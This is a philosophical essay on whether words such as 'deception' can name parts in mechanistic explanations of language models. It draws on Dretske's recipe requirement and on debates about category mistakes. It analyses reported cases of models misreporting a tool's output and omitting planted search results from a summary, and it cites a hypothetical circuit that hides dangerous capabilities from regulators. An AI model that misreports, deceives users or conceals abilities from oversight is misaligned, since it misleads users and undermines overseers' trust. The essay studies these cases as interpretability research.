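# Can intentional terms such as deception figure in mechanistic explanations of neural networks?

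## What is being asked, and what is a mechanistic explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by finding their internal parts and working out what each part does. It exists because nobody designs those parts. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers design only the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

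Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often name what they find with words from everyday psychology, such as a deception feature, an honesty direction, a belief or a plan. Such a word might identify something that helps explain the network's behavior, or it might only restate, at the level of the network's parts, the behavior that needed explaining. Which of these it does is partly a question in the philosophy of science, about what makes an explanation mechanistic, and partly one in the philosophy of mind, about what it takes to believe, intend or deceive.

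### A misreported number

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, describes a case in which the problem arises in practice. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a maths problem and a software tool that they had set up to return a wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model then reported that the tool had returned 491.

When the researchers first looked at the model's internals, they found features related to bugs and deception (a feature is, roughly, a pattern of internal activity with an identifiable meaning). They began to wonder whether the model had misreported the result on purpose. Saying only that the model misled its user and that a deception feature was active would leave open what the feature did, if anything, even though it sounds like an explanation.

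The researchers then computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. It showed two competing routes. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for "ends in 92". The other ran from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, through a feature for "ends in 91". This second route had more influence on the output. Anthropic therefore attributed the false report to the model attending to its earlier computation rather than to intentional deception.

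Deception features did activate, but those that Anthropic displays fired on the text after the number, too late to have produced it. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic thinks the model gave the number for an innocent reason and afterwards registered its own report as misleading. This is one graph of one episode, which is too little to generalise from. But if Anthropic is right, a deception feature can be active even when deception does nothing to produce the behaviour.

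### Intentional terms, deception and lying

An intentional term is a word for a state or an act that is about something. *Believe*, *intend*, *deceive* and *be honest* are intentional terms, because a belief is a belief that something is so, and a deceiver deceives someone about something. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The name is confusing because "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose", which is also what Anthropic means by "intentional deception". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps distinguish the two senses. One person believes that the house is on fire, and another intends to make it true that the house is on fire. Both states have intentionality because they are about the same proposition, but only the second is an intention.

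Deceiving involves both intentionality and intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. On the traditional definition, she has misled him without deceiving him, because she did not intend to cause his false belief.

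Lying differs from deception. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. An older definition adds that the speaker must intend the hearer to believe the statement. Philosophers still argue over this addition, mostly because of bald-faced lies, such as when a guilty witness says "I did not do it" despite overwhelming evidence and expects nobody to believe him. Under either definition, whether someone has lied depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the hearer is fooled.

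Some lies do not deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation believes that his comrade is hiding with his cousins, but tells his guards that the man is in the cemetery. By bad luck, the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, since he did not believe what he asserted, but he has given the guards no false belief about where his comrade is. It is also possible to deceive without lying. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man who wants to catch a thief packs a bag as though for a journey, without asserting anything.

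These distinctions matter in practice. Anthropic's system card for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test on an unfinished version of the model. An auditing program gave it fake search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research amid a scandal. The user could not see these results. The model ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field from what it already knew. Anthropic calls this "lying by omission". On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so one can deceive by omission but not lie by omission. If the model lied, it did so in the summary. If it deceived the user by omission, it left out the news *in order to* make the user believe something false, which is a much stronger claim than that it left out the news. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause was training that had taught the model to ignore suspicious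 tool outputs.

Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether language models have beliefs and intentions at all. We can avoid the controversy with a weaker definition, on which a model deceives whenever it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misread, whatever happens inside it. That may be a sensible standard for a regulator, but it removes the reason for looking inside the model, because the outputs and their effect on users already settle whether it deceived. People who hope to detect deception from a model's internals assume a richer definition, which requires beliefs and intentions or close functional analogues of them. This richer definition is the one that raises the question about parts.

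### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Williams and colleagues start from an account of mechanistic explanation that goes back to a 2000 paper by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, as do Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. On this account, a mechanistic explanation begins with a phenomenon, something a system does or can do. It then identifies the parts of the system that are responsible, describes what each part does, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

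A mechanism, unlike a heap, depends on how its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a clock with a pile of sand. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. A clock's parts must be in the right places and act at the right times, so a list of them does not explain how the clock keeps time.

An account of how a capacity works also differs from an account of how it arose. For example, we could describe the working parts that store people's memories of events without explaining how children develop the ability to store them. The distinction also applies to neural networks. A network's training history may explain why it can do something, as in Anthropic's suggestion about the search results, without explaining what happens inside the network when it does it.

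Researchers find out whether a part matters mostly by intervening on it. On the interventionist view of causation, which Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. Craver and others add a test for whether a part is a component of a mechanism, which is that changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change the part. Some critics think this second test is incoherent, and the dispute is unresolved. But hardly anyone in the debate denies that explanation takes more than correlation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

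For present purposes, the opposite of a mechanistic explanation is a redescription, which can be very detailed but does not identify parts whose activities make a difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law, for example, does not explain why a gas expands when it gets hot, since it is itself a general description of how gases behave. Millière and Buckner warn of a "Re-description Fallacy" about language models, which is trying to settle what a model can or cannot do by remarking, correctly, that it only predicts the next word or only multiplies matrices. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network would be useless as an explanation if it did not show which causal paths lead from a given input to a given output.

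Kästner and Crook illustrate the contrast in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An analyst can highlight the label as the region of the image that swayed the result, but this does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found units deep in the network that respond both to pictures and to written words. Knowing about these units makes the mistake easy to explain and lets one predict it for labels nobody has tried.

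Mechanisms are nested. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity of a part, while another may explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues stress that neither level is more mechanistic than the other. "Part" and "capacity" are therefore relative terms, since the activity of a part at one level is a capacity to be explained at the next.

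### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The single positions in that list, called neurons, make poor parts for a mechanistic explanation because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for *directions*. A list of numbers defines a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of many neurons. Researchers most often use "feature" to mean a direction or unit that seems to stand for something identifiable.

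A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how it works. An encoder turns the activation h at some layer, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list of m numbers, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. A common rule keeps only the k largest of these and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then builds an approximation of h from the numbers that remain. If the approximation is good, one can treat the activation as a sum of a few features. The dictionaries can be very large, and the one that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.5 held about three million features.

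The autoencoder produces unnamed directions, which people label, typically after looking at the texts on which a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Anthropic's "fraud/deception" feature got its label because it fired on descriptions of scams and raised the odds of words such as "fake", "false" and "disguise". Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this approach, in which researchers find a component and then ask what it does, from starting with a concept and searching for a matching component. The monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 partly took the second approach. Anthropic chose a list of concepts, including deception and distress, before using an automated pipeline to pick out the corresponding features.

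The simplest tool of the concept-first approach is the probe, a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

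To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to the activations during a run, or removing it, and see how the output changes. This is an intervention in the interventionist's sense, but a change in behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. When Anthropic suppressed directions linked to Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour in its automated audits rose modestly. Suppressing random features had a similar though weaker effect, so some of the change evidently came from disturbing the network at all.

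A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. The competing "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" routes are a small example. Describing them comes closest to what Machamer, Darden and Craver had in mind, because the description identifies the parts, what each part does and what results from their competition. If the account is correct, blocking the route from the precomputed answer should make the model output 492.

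### What "deception" can name

Researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to mean the thing in the world that the direction stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend that the field adopt an old philosophical distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal item that carries a representation, and the content is what the vehicle represents. If a certain direction is active when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and the network makes use of that fact, then the direction, which is a list of numbers, is a vehicle and the bridge is its content.

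Nobody makes this mistake with the bridge, but it is easy to make with mental words, because a network, unlike a strait, is a place where one might expect to find deception. "Deception feature" is a compound noun, like "smoke detector" and "smoke machine", and its grammar does not show whether the feature registers deception or produces it. A mental word in an account of a network can serve any of three purposes.

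An intentional term such as "deception" can name **the capacity to be explained**. "This model can deceive its users" is a claim about the whole system and its effect on people. On the richer notion of deception, the claim is true only if the system has something like beliefs and intentions. An explanation starts from this claim, and restating it in other words only redescribes the capacity.

The term "deception" can name **the content of a part**. The "fraud/deception" feature represents deception, or something near it, but it need not deceive anybody, just as a paragraph about a swindle need not. Anthropic found this feature active when a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to play a human character in a harmless role play. The model may have been assessing whether the role play was dishonest, or it may have wrongly classified it as dishonest, which Anthropic could not rule out. Either way, the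 feature represented deception when no one was deceiving anyone. On Anthropic's account, the features that fired after "491" also represented deception in this sense, marking the report as misleading after it was written.

An intentional term can also name **what a part itself does or is**. Williams and colleagues imagine three "deceptive" circuits: one notices regulatory oversight and conceals the model's dangerous abilities, another holds back the home addresses of public figures, and another withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. They are interested in how these circuits differ ethically, but "deceptive" could also mean two different things here. It might mean only that the circuit contributes to deception by the whole model. In that case "deceptive" still describes the model's capacity, and the circuit's own job might just be to detect certain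 phrases and suppress certain outputs. Or it might mean that the circuit itself deceives, in that it takes something to be false and aims to have someone believe it. Then the part has the very capacity it was supposed to explain, which the philosopher Fred Dretske's requirement on such explanations rules out.

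## What does Dretske's requirement demand?

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (1994) says that to understand a mind, we would need something like a blueprint or recipe for assembling a thinker out of parts we already understand. He describes this as an engineer's ideal of understanding and thinks it applies to minds as much as to any other contraption.

Dretske admits that the title overstates his view. A person can understand how something works and still be unable to build one, because she cannot afford the materials, is too clumsy, or is not legally allowed to. To understand it, she only needs to know how the parts go together.

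Being able to build a thing is not enough to understand it either. Dretske's son once assembled a television from a kit by following the instructions, but he knew next to nothing about electricity and still had no idea how television worked. Dretske also imagines a "gizmo", made by soldering a snaggle to a radzak. Someone who does not know what those parts are will learn little about gizmos by making one. The developers of language models design only the training process, so they are in much the same position as the son.

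### Cake from cake

Dretske next explains his rule about parts, in a passage quoted in *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of philosophy course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi. By parts we already understand, he means "parts that do not already possess the capacity or feature" that the recipe is for. A recipe for cake cannot list a cake among its ingredients, "not even a small cake". As a boy, Dretske tried to make fudge by melting fudge in a frying pan, but he only ruined the pan.

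Two of his other examples show how much the rule allows. A cookie recipe can list gumdrops, which are candy, because the recipe is for cookies, but a candy recipe that lists them will not help anyone understand what candy is. One can also make a big cake by joining small cakes. Dretske says this might help someone understand what a *big* cake is, but not what a cake is.

He also concludes that a recipe for thought cannot use anyone else's thoughts as an ingredient. If a machine's states are about something only because people interpret them that way, we have used those people's thoughts to explain the machine's. A decade earlier, in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) made a similar objection to the view, common among cognitive scientists at the time, that information is something minds read into otherwise meaningless events. He argues that a theory of cognition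 that starts from interpreters "assumes what is to be explained", since the ability to interpret is one of the things we wanted to understand.

### The exact rule

Dretske says that he does not know how to make all the right qualifications to his title, and he does not try. An exact version of the rule therefore has to go a little beyond his words:

> If parts p₁, …, pₙ explain capacity C of system S, then no part among p₁, …, pₙ has C.

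An explanation must use parts that lack the capacity being explained, but this condition is weak. Snaggles and radzaks meet it, because neither is a gizmo, yet the person with the soldering iron still doesn't understand how a gizmo works. Dretske glosses "parts you already understand" as parts that lack the capacity, but his own example shows that a part can lack the capacity without being understood. In a neural network, the condition is very easy to meet if we choose small enough parts. No single multiplication deceives anyone, so a complete list of the multiplications a model performs would meet the condition, but it would fail as an explanation for the reason Millière and Buckner gave about complete mathematical descriptions.

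In another respect, the rule is too strict because, taken literally, it excludes some good explanations. Suppose ten clerks produce a firm's accounts, each by adding up one column, and one of them could do all the accounts alone. She has the capacity we are explaining, but the explanation doesn't use it. The sensible reading is that an explanation of C must not *rely* on any part having C.

The rule is also relative to C, as the gumdrops show, so the same part can be acceptable in one explanation and useless in another. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle illustrates this. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together Chinese answers that a native speaker would find sensible. Searle concludes that following rules for symbols does not amount to understanding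 Chinese. The philosopher Ned Block replies, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi summarises him, that the man and his rulebook together make up a system that understands Chinese, although the man is unaware of it.

If Block is right that the system understands Chinese, the man can be part of the explanation of how it does so, because he understands English but not Chinese. But using him to explain how anything can understand a language would be like listing a cake as an ingredient in a cake recipe, because he must already understand the language the rulebook is written in.

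The same is true of deception on the richer definition. A system might have one part that tracks whether a statement is true, another that predicts what the user will conclude from it, and a third that picks the statement whose predicted effect best serves some goal. These descriptions all use intentional terms, but none of the parts deceives anyone, so the explanation meets Dretske's requirement if deception is the capacity to be explained. It doesn't meet the requirement if we want to explain how a physical system can have states that are about something, because each part already has such states.

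### A compass as an ingredient

Dretske thinks that some intentionality is easy to come by and that we may include it among the ingredients of a mind. He accepts Searle's point that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for a mind, and asks what we would have to add. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi explains his answer with the example of buying a compass at a hardware store.

The argument depends on a test that philosophers use for intentionality. In most sentences, we can swap one name for another name of the same thing without making a true sentence false. Reports of belief are different. Jay may believe that Peter Parker is a college student and deny that Spiderman is one, although they are the same person. Philosophers call such contexts *intensional*, with an s. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* reconstructs the argument as follows:

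1. If attributing a property to a thing creates an intensional context, the thing has original intentionality, meaning aboutness that it does not owe to anyone's interpretation.
2. Saying that a compass indicates magnetic north creates an intensional context. Magnetic north is, roughly, where polar bears live, but it is false that the compass indicates the habitat of polar bears. If all the bears moved south, the needle would not follow them.
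3. So a compass has original intentionality.

The course notes leave students to find counterexamples to the first premise, and an ordinary lock seems to be one. A lock is disposed to open for keys of a certain shape. Suppose that all the keys of that shape, and no others, happen to be brass. The lock would still not be disposed to open for brass keys, since a brass key of another shape would not turn in it. The context is therefore intensional, but hardly anyone would say that a lock is *about* keys.

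Dretske could reply that the lock has a trace of intentionality too, and that a trace is all he wants from the compass. His 1983 theory suggests such a reply, because it traces the intensional contexts to lawful dependence, which is everywhere in nature. The needle depends by law on the magnetic field and only by accident on the bears. On this theory, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

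> P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in and none about the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72°F, because its reading does not depend on the temperature next door.

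Dretske's definition of information seems to violate his own requirement, because it includes a term, k, for what the receiver already knows, and knowledge is one of the things he wants to explain by means of information. He answers that we can eliminate k by applying the definition again. What the receiver knows came from information it received earlier, which we can define in the same way. For this to work, the series has to begin with a signal that informs a receiver who knows nothing yet about the matter. Dretske evidently thinks there are such signals, since he says that information existed before we did and was the raw material for minds.

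### What the compass lacks

A compass still falls well short of a mind, because it cannot be wrong in the way a belief can. This follows from Dretske's definition, which requires the probability of s being F to be 1, so no signal can carry the information that s is F when s is not F. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. *Robot Intentionality IV*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, points out that a compass needle near a stronger magnet swings towards that magnet but still tracks the field around it as accurately as before.

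Beliefs, however, can be false. A cow in a field late in the evening can cause someone to believe that there is a horse in the field. A theory of belief has to explain why this belief is false, and why it is about a horse rather than a horse-or-a-cow-in-poor-light. Either animal can cause the belief, but if the belief were that there is a horse or a cow in poor light, it would be true.

We call a compass wrong when a lump of iron pulls it off north, since people made compasses to find north. But that purpose comes from us, so an explanation of minds that relied on it would be circular. Dretske therefore looks for *natural* functions, which an indicator has whether or not anyone assigns it a job. In the 1983 theory, an internal structure, presumably a neural one, acquires the role of carrying a certain piece of information during learning. If something else later sets the structure off, it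 fails in its role, and Dretske identifies this failure with false belief.

If the theory works, it follows the rule. It would explain misrepresentation by combining an indicator with a history of learning, neither of which can misrepresent anything without the other. The rule allows the indicator to have modest intentionality, because the theory is not meant to explain that intentionality.

Under this theory, a recipe in Dretske's sense can also include more than a mechanistic explanation usually does. He remarks that there are recipes for making Rembrandts and $100 bills, but that most of us cannot use them because some recipes "require a special cook". A perfect counterfeit banknote has the right parts in the right arrangement but is not money. Similarly, if belief depends on a history of learning, an account of a system's present parts may leave out something that makes its states beliefs,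 even if it explains everything the system does.

Deception requires that both the deceiver and the victim be able to misrepresent. The deceiver must have beliefs, which are states that can be false, and the victim must end up with a false belief. So a compass-like part cannot deceive, but it can still appear in an explanation of deception or belief. The table applies this rule to several kinds of part, using the richer definition of deception and assuming that Dretske is right about compasses.

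| Part that the explanation relies on | To explain deceiving | To explain believing | To explain being about anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part that itself deceives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A part that has beliefs but deceives nobody | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A part that indicates something, as a compass does | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A part that only adds numbers and indicates nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |

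### Opium and its dormitive virtue

People often illustrate empty explanation with a joke from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In a mock examination at the end, a doctor asks a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate replies that opium has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep, and the chorus applauds him.

The candidate's mistake is slightly different from the one Dretske's rule excludes. He names no part of opium, and attributes the capacity the examiner asked about to the whole drug. This is closest to melting fudge to make fudge. He would have broken Dretske's rule if he had said that opium *contains* something with a dormitive virtue.

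That answer would have been better than the one he gave. It implies that something in the drug causes the sleep, rather than the patient's expectations or the wine he took it in. It also suggests separating the ingredients and testing them one at a time. Early in the nineteenth century, the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium, and morphine puts people to sleep. Doctors then knew which part of the drug mattered and could measure doses properly. By Dretske's rule, however, "opium puts people to sleep because it contains morphine, which puts people to sleep" does not explain the capacity. To explain it, we have to add that morphine binds to receptors on nerve cells, though a receptor does not itself put anyone to sleep, and makes many of those cells less likely to fire.

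So an explanation that breaks the rule can still reveal where a capacity is located. But it does not tell us how the capacity works, and we risk stopping there because we have found a part with the right name.

### Magnets, crowds and dishonest salesmen

Some good explanations seem to break the rule. For example, a crowd on a bridge weighs five tonnes because of what each person in it weighs. This is not a serious counterexample, because the crowd's weight is just the sum of the individual weights, so the explanation is not mechanistic.

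A bar magnet is a harder case, because organisation does matter there. Iron consists of many small regions called domains, each of which is a tiny magnet. The domains in ordinary iron point in different directions, so their fields largely cancel, but in a magnetised bar enough of them line up for their fields to add together. This alignment explains why one bar picks up nails and another bar of the same metal does not, and the explanation uses parts that are already magnets.

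Describing the capacity more narrowly would make the rule too easy to satisfy. No single magnetic domain can pick up a nail, and no single person weighs five tonnes, so no part would have the capacity being explained. A recipe for a cake that feeds forty guests could then start with small cakes, which cannot feed that many, and it would still not tell us what a cake is. Similarly, we could explain how a system deceives experts by giving it a part that can deceive only children. Dretske's phrase about the small cake rules out such explanations, since it excludes ingredients that have the feature even to a small degree.

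A better response is that the magnet explanation explains why one bar has a strong magnetic field when another has almost none, but not what magnetism is. Similarly, the weights of the people in a crowd explain how much weight is on the bridge, but this explanation assumes that we know what weight is. Both cases are like the big cake, which Dretske allowed. An explanation of how much of a capacity a system has can cite parts that also have the capacity, as long as it shows how their contributions combine.

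Dretske's rule requires an explanation of a capacity to use parts that lack it, but it does not guarantee that every capacity has such an explanation. Magnetism may not have one. A domain is magnetic mainly because of the electrons in its atoms, but each electron is also a tiny magnet, and physicists know of no smaller parts that would explain why. Dretske is confident that thought has such an explanation because of his naturalism, the view that minds are part of the natural world that the sciences describe. Someone who believed that thought was as basic as the magnetism of an electron could accept the rule and deny that there is any recipe for thought.

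Questions about *when* a system uses a capacity are different again, because their answers can presuppose the capacity. Suppose all the dogs in a kennel start barking at three in the morning because one of them heard a fox and barked first. This explanation relies on the first dog's ability to bark. It is a good explanation of why the kennel became noisy at three, but it doesn't explain how dogs bark. Dretske's own theory of structuring causes addresses another question about behaviour, which is how a part came to be wired to its effect.

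All of this applies to deception. Suppose that a firm deceived twice as many customers this year as last year, and an investigator finds that this happened because it hired two dishonest salesmen in January. Each salesman has the same capacity to deceive that we attribute to the firm, and uses it in the way that customers complain of, but nobody would reject the finding for that reason. It explains the increase, it predicts which customers were affected, and the firm can use it to decide whom to dismiss. But it doesn't explain what goes on in anyone who deceives, and an investigator who wanted to know that would still have to study the salesmen.

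## Is it a category mistake to apply mental words to parts?

Dretske's requirement allows an explanation of deception to use a part that has beliefs, as long as that part does not itself deceive anyone. Some philosophers would reject such an explanation whether or not it is circular, because they think a sentence such as "this circuit believes that the user is a child" makes no sense and so cannot be true or explain anything.

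A circular explanation, like the one about opium, at least makes sense and may even be true. According to the category-mistake objection, talk of deceiving circuits is senseless, and calling a circuit honest would be just as senseless. This objection also rules out much more than Dretske does, because it applies to every intentional term, whatever capacity we want to explain. If the objection is right, a recipe for a deceiver cannot include a part that believes things either.

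### Ryle's visitor

The phrase "category mistake" comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagines a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way everything he has already seen is organised, but the visitor thinks it is one more building. Ryle thought that philosophers who followed Descartes made the same mistake about the mind by treating it as an extra thing behind what people say and do.

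The visitor would still be confused after seeing every building in Oxford. But Ryle does not deny that the university exists, and it can do things such as award degrees. So someone who compares deception in a neural network to the university can accept that the network deceives people, and deny only that deception is one of the network's parts.

The comparison does not settle how a university's activities are spread among its parts. One university may make all its admissions decisions in a single office, while another leaves them to dozens of departments. We have to look to find out which, and looking for an admissions office is not the mistake Ryle described.

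### Only whole animals believe

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a more specific objection in a 2003 book, where they accused many leading neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). The fallacy is to describe the brain in terms that make sense only for the whole animal. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they trace the idea to Aristotle, who said that calling the soul angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds. They think that a person can be angry or believe something, but her brain can't.

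Bennett and Hacker do not claim that minds are something beyond mechanisms. A clock keeps time by entirely mechanical means, even though its cogs do not keep time themselves. They also allow that some psychological words apply to parts of the body, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

The clock example does not show that mental words are *senseless* when we apply them to parts. "This cog keeps time" is false, but we understand it. For the stronger conclusion, Bennett and Hacker rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being and what "resembles (behaves like) a living human being" that it sees or is blind. They take him to mean that we learn words like "believe" together with the kinds of behaviour that justify using them. A person can have a belief without showing it, but we cannot sensibly say that something has beliefs if it could never behave in the relevant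 ways. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there, we can say that she thinks the cat is under the sofa. A piece of her cortex cannot look for the cat or seem puzzled when it is not there, so on this view it makes no sense to say that the piece of cortex thinks so.

This argument assumes that we can settle what a word applies to before doing any experiments, an assumption that *Sculpting the space of actions* (Keestra, 2014) criticises. Bennett and Hacker compare their task to fixing a unit of measurement, which scientists then use, and they illustrate it with words such as "vixen", which means a female fox. Keestra replies that "conscious" is much less settled than "vixen", since competent speakers, including philosophers, have long disagreed about it. The same is true of "lie". If competent speakers disagree about whether bald-faced lies count as lies,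 it is hard to see how the rules for using the word could already settle what we may say about circuits.

Bennett and Hacker make another point that does not depend on their theory of meaning. We can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the tree does not contain that information the way a book does. Similarly, they say, a brain does not necessarily encode the information that scientists can derive from it. The reason for caution about probes is similar.

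### Sort of believing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was one of the main targets of Bennett and Hacker's book, although he too had warned against mixing talk of people with talk of their brains. Hornsby (2000) recounts in *Personal and sub personal* that Dennett distinguished in 1969 between explanations about people and "sub-personal" explanations about brains and nervous systems, a distinction he found implicit in Ryle and Wittgenstein.

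Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs. But he thinks a part can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, much as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. According to the review *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), he considers it an empirical discovery that brains do things very like what people do when they believe or decide, and he thinks it is progress to extend those words to what brains do.

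Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can say that Daddy is a doctor and point to his office, but no part of her brain can do anything like that. They add that one could also call a brain "sort of" an ocean, because it has waves. In their view, saying that the hippocampus "sort of" remembers things for a short while does not explain how anyone remembers. They accept that an analogy can be fruitful in science, as when thinking of electricity as a fluid led to a mathematical theory that physicists could test. But they think that saying a thermostat "sort of" believes the room is too hot has added nothing to engineering.

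*Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) defends Dennett using exceptions that Bennett and Hacker themselves allow. They accept that a mental word can apply to a part if it is used as a metaphor, in a derived sense, by analogy, or as a homonym. Balderas Rosas argues that Dennett uses mental words in a technical sense. When Dennett describes a part of the brain as deciding something, he is assigning it a function, and scientists can discard the word once they know how the part performs that function.

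I think this is a good reply to the charge of talking nonsense, but it makes the mental word a placeholder, so an explanation that still contains the word is unfinished. Anyone who applies the word to a part also has to say what would count against doing so, because the ordinary test, watching what the believer does, is no longer available.

### Do everyday words match the parts?

Empirical evidence also gives us reason to doubt that mental words name parts of the brain. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, describes a brain region, the left posterior lateral fusiform, that is active when people read words, sort pictures of animals, and process information from sight and touch. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that its function is "sensorimotor integration", which covers all of these tasks, but critics replied that the label was too broad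 to explain anything. Dewhurst concludes that everyday psychology is for interpreting what whole people do, and that we should not expect its categories to match the underlying mechanisms.

Intentions may be a similar case. *No intentions in the brain* discusses an argument by Uithol, Burnston and Haselager that the processes behind human action are too changeable and sensitive to context to fit our concept of an intention. If they are right, we will not find a part of the brain that corresponds to an intention. That would be a finding about brains, so it would give us a reason to check whether networks are similar, but it would not show that the question is meaningless.

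### Neurons that prefer

The philosopher Carrie Figdor takes almost the opposite view to Bennett and Hacker. Biologists routinely write that neurons prefer certain stimuli and that fruit flies make decisions. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2017) argues that we should read such claims literally unless we have a reason not to. A review of her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents her argument as a process of elimination. Scientists who write this way could be talking nonsense, using metaphors, using the words in a technical sense, or speaking literally, and she rejects every option except the last. She also opposes coining a separate word for what neurons do, because she thinks it would hide a real continuity between them and us.

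In a blog post about the book, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor says that although we may have learned about minds from the human case, this does not make humans the standard for having a psychological capacity. In another, *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she challenges her opponents to distinguish human preferring from neuronal preferring without assuming their own view is correct. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) replies that most of these uses of psychological words merely extend existing senses, which may concern only behaviour.

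Figdor's view would do little to support the way researchers name features in language models. According to New Books Network's *Carrie Figdor, "Pieces of Mind"*, her claim is about "regimented scientific contexts" in which the best models of a system need psychological words. When neuroscientists say that a neuron prefers vertical edges, they mean something quite exact about how strongly it responds to different edges. By contrast, researchers often name a "deception feature" by looking at the texts that activate it.

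Her view also brings back Dretske's problem, because the more literally we apply a mental word to a part, the less the part can help explain the same capacity in the whole. If neurons prefer things in exactly the sense that people do, we cannot use their preferences to explain how anything can prefer one thing to another. Dennett avoids this because, on his account, a part has only something *like* the capacity we are explaining.

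### When is a mental word inert?

In *Intentional concepts in cognitive neuroscience* (2014), the philosopher of science Samuli Pöyhönen argues that Bennett and Hacker go too far in treating mental words for parts of the brain as confused in general. He thinks we should judge such words by what they contribute to explanations. Sometimes they contribute nothing, and he calls the resulting claims "explanatorily inert". But he thinks they can also belong in a mechanistic explanation, as tools for the functional analysis of what we want to explain.

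A functional analysis breaks a capacity down into simpler tasks, without yet saying which parts perform them. In Pöyhönen's simplified account, scientists identify the phenomenon, break it down into tasks, and then look for the parts and activities responsible. In practice these steps overlap, and scientists often revise the list of tasks as they learn about the parts. He also warns that the tasks may not correspond neatly to separate physical structures. A mental word can therefore be useful for describing a task even if no single part performs it.

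Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Pöyhönen does not base his argument on it. He argues that the stance is not a theory of how parts cause things, so we cannot use it to decide whether a mental word belongs in a causal explanation. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* lists him among several philosophers who object that the stance turns beliefs into abstractions that cannot influence behaviour.

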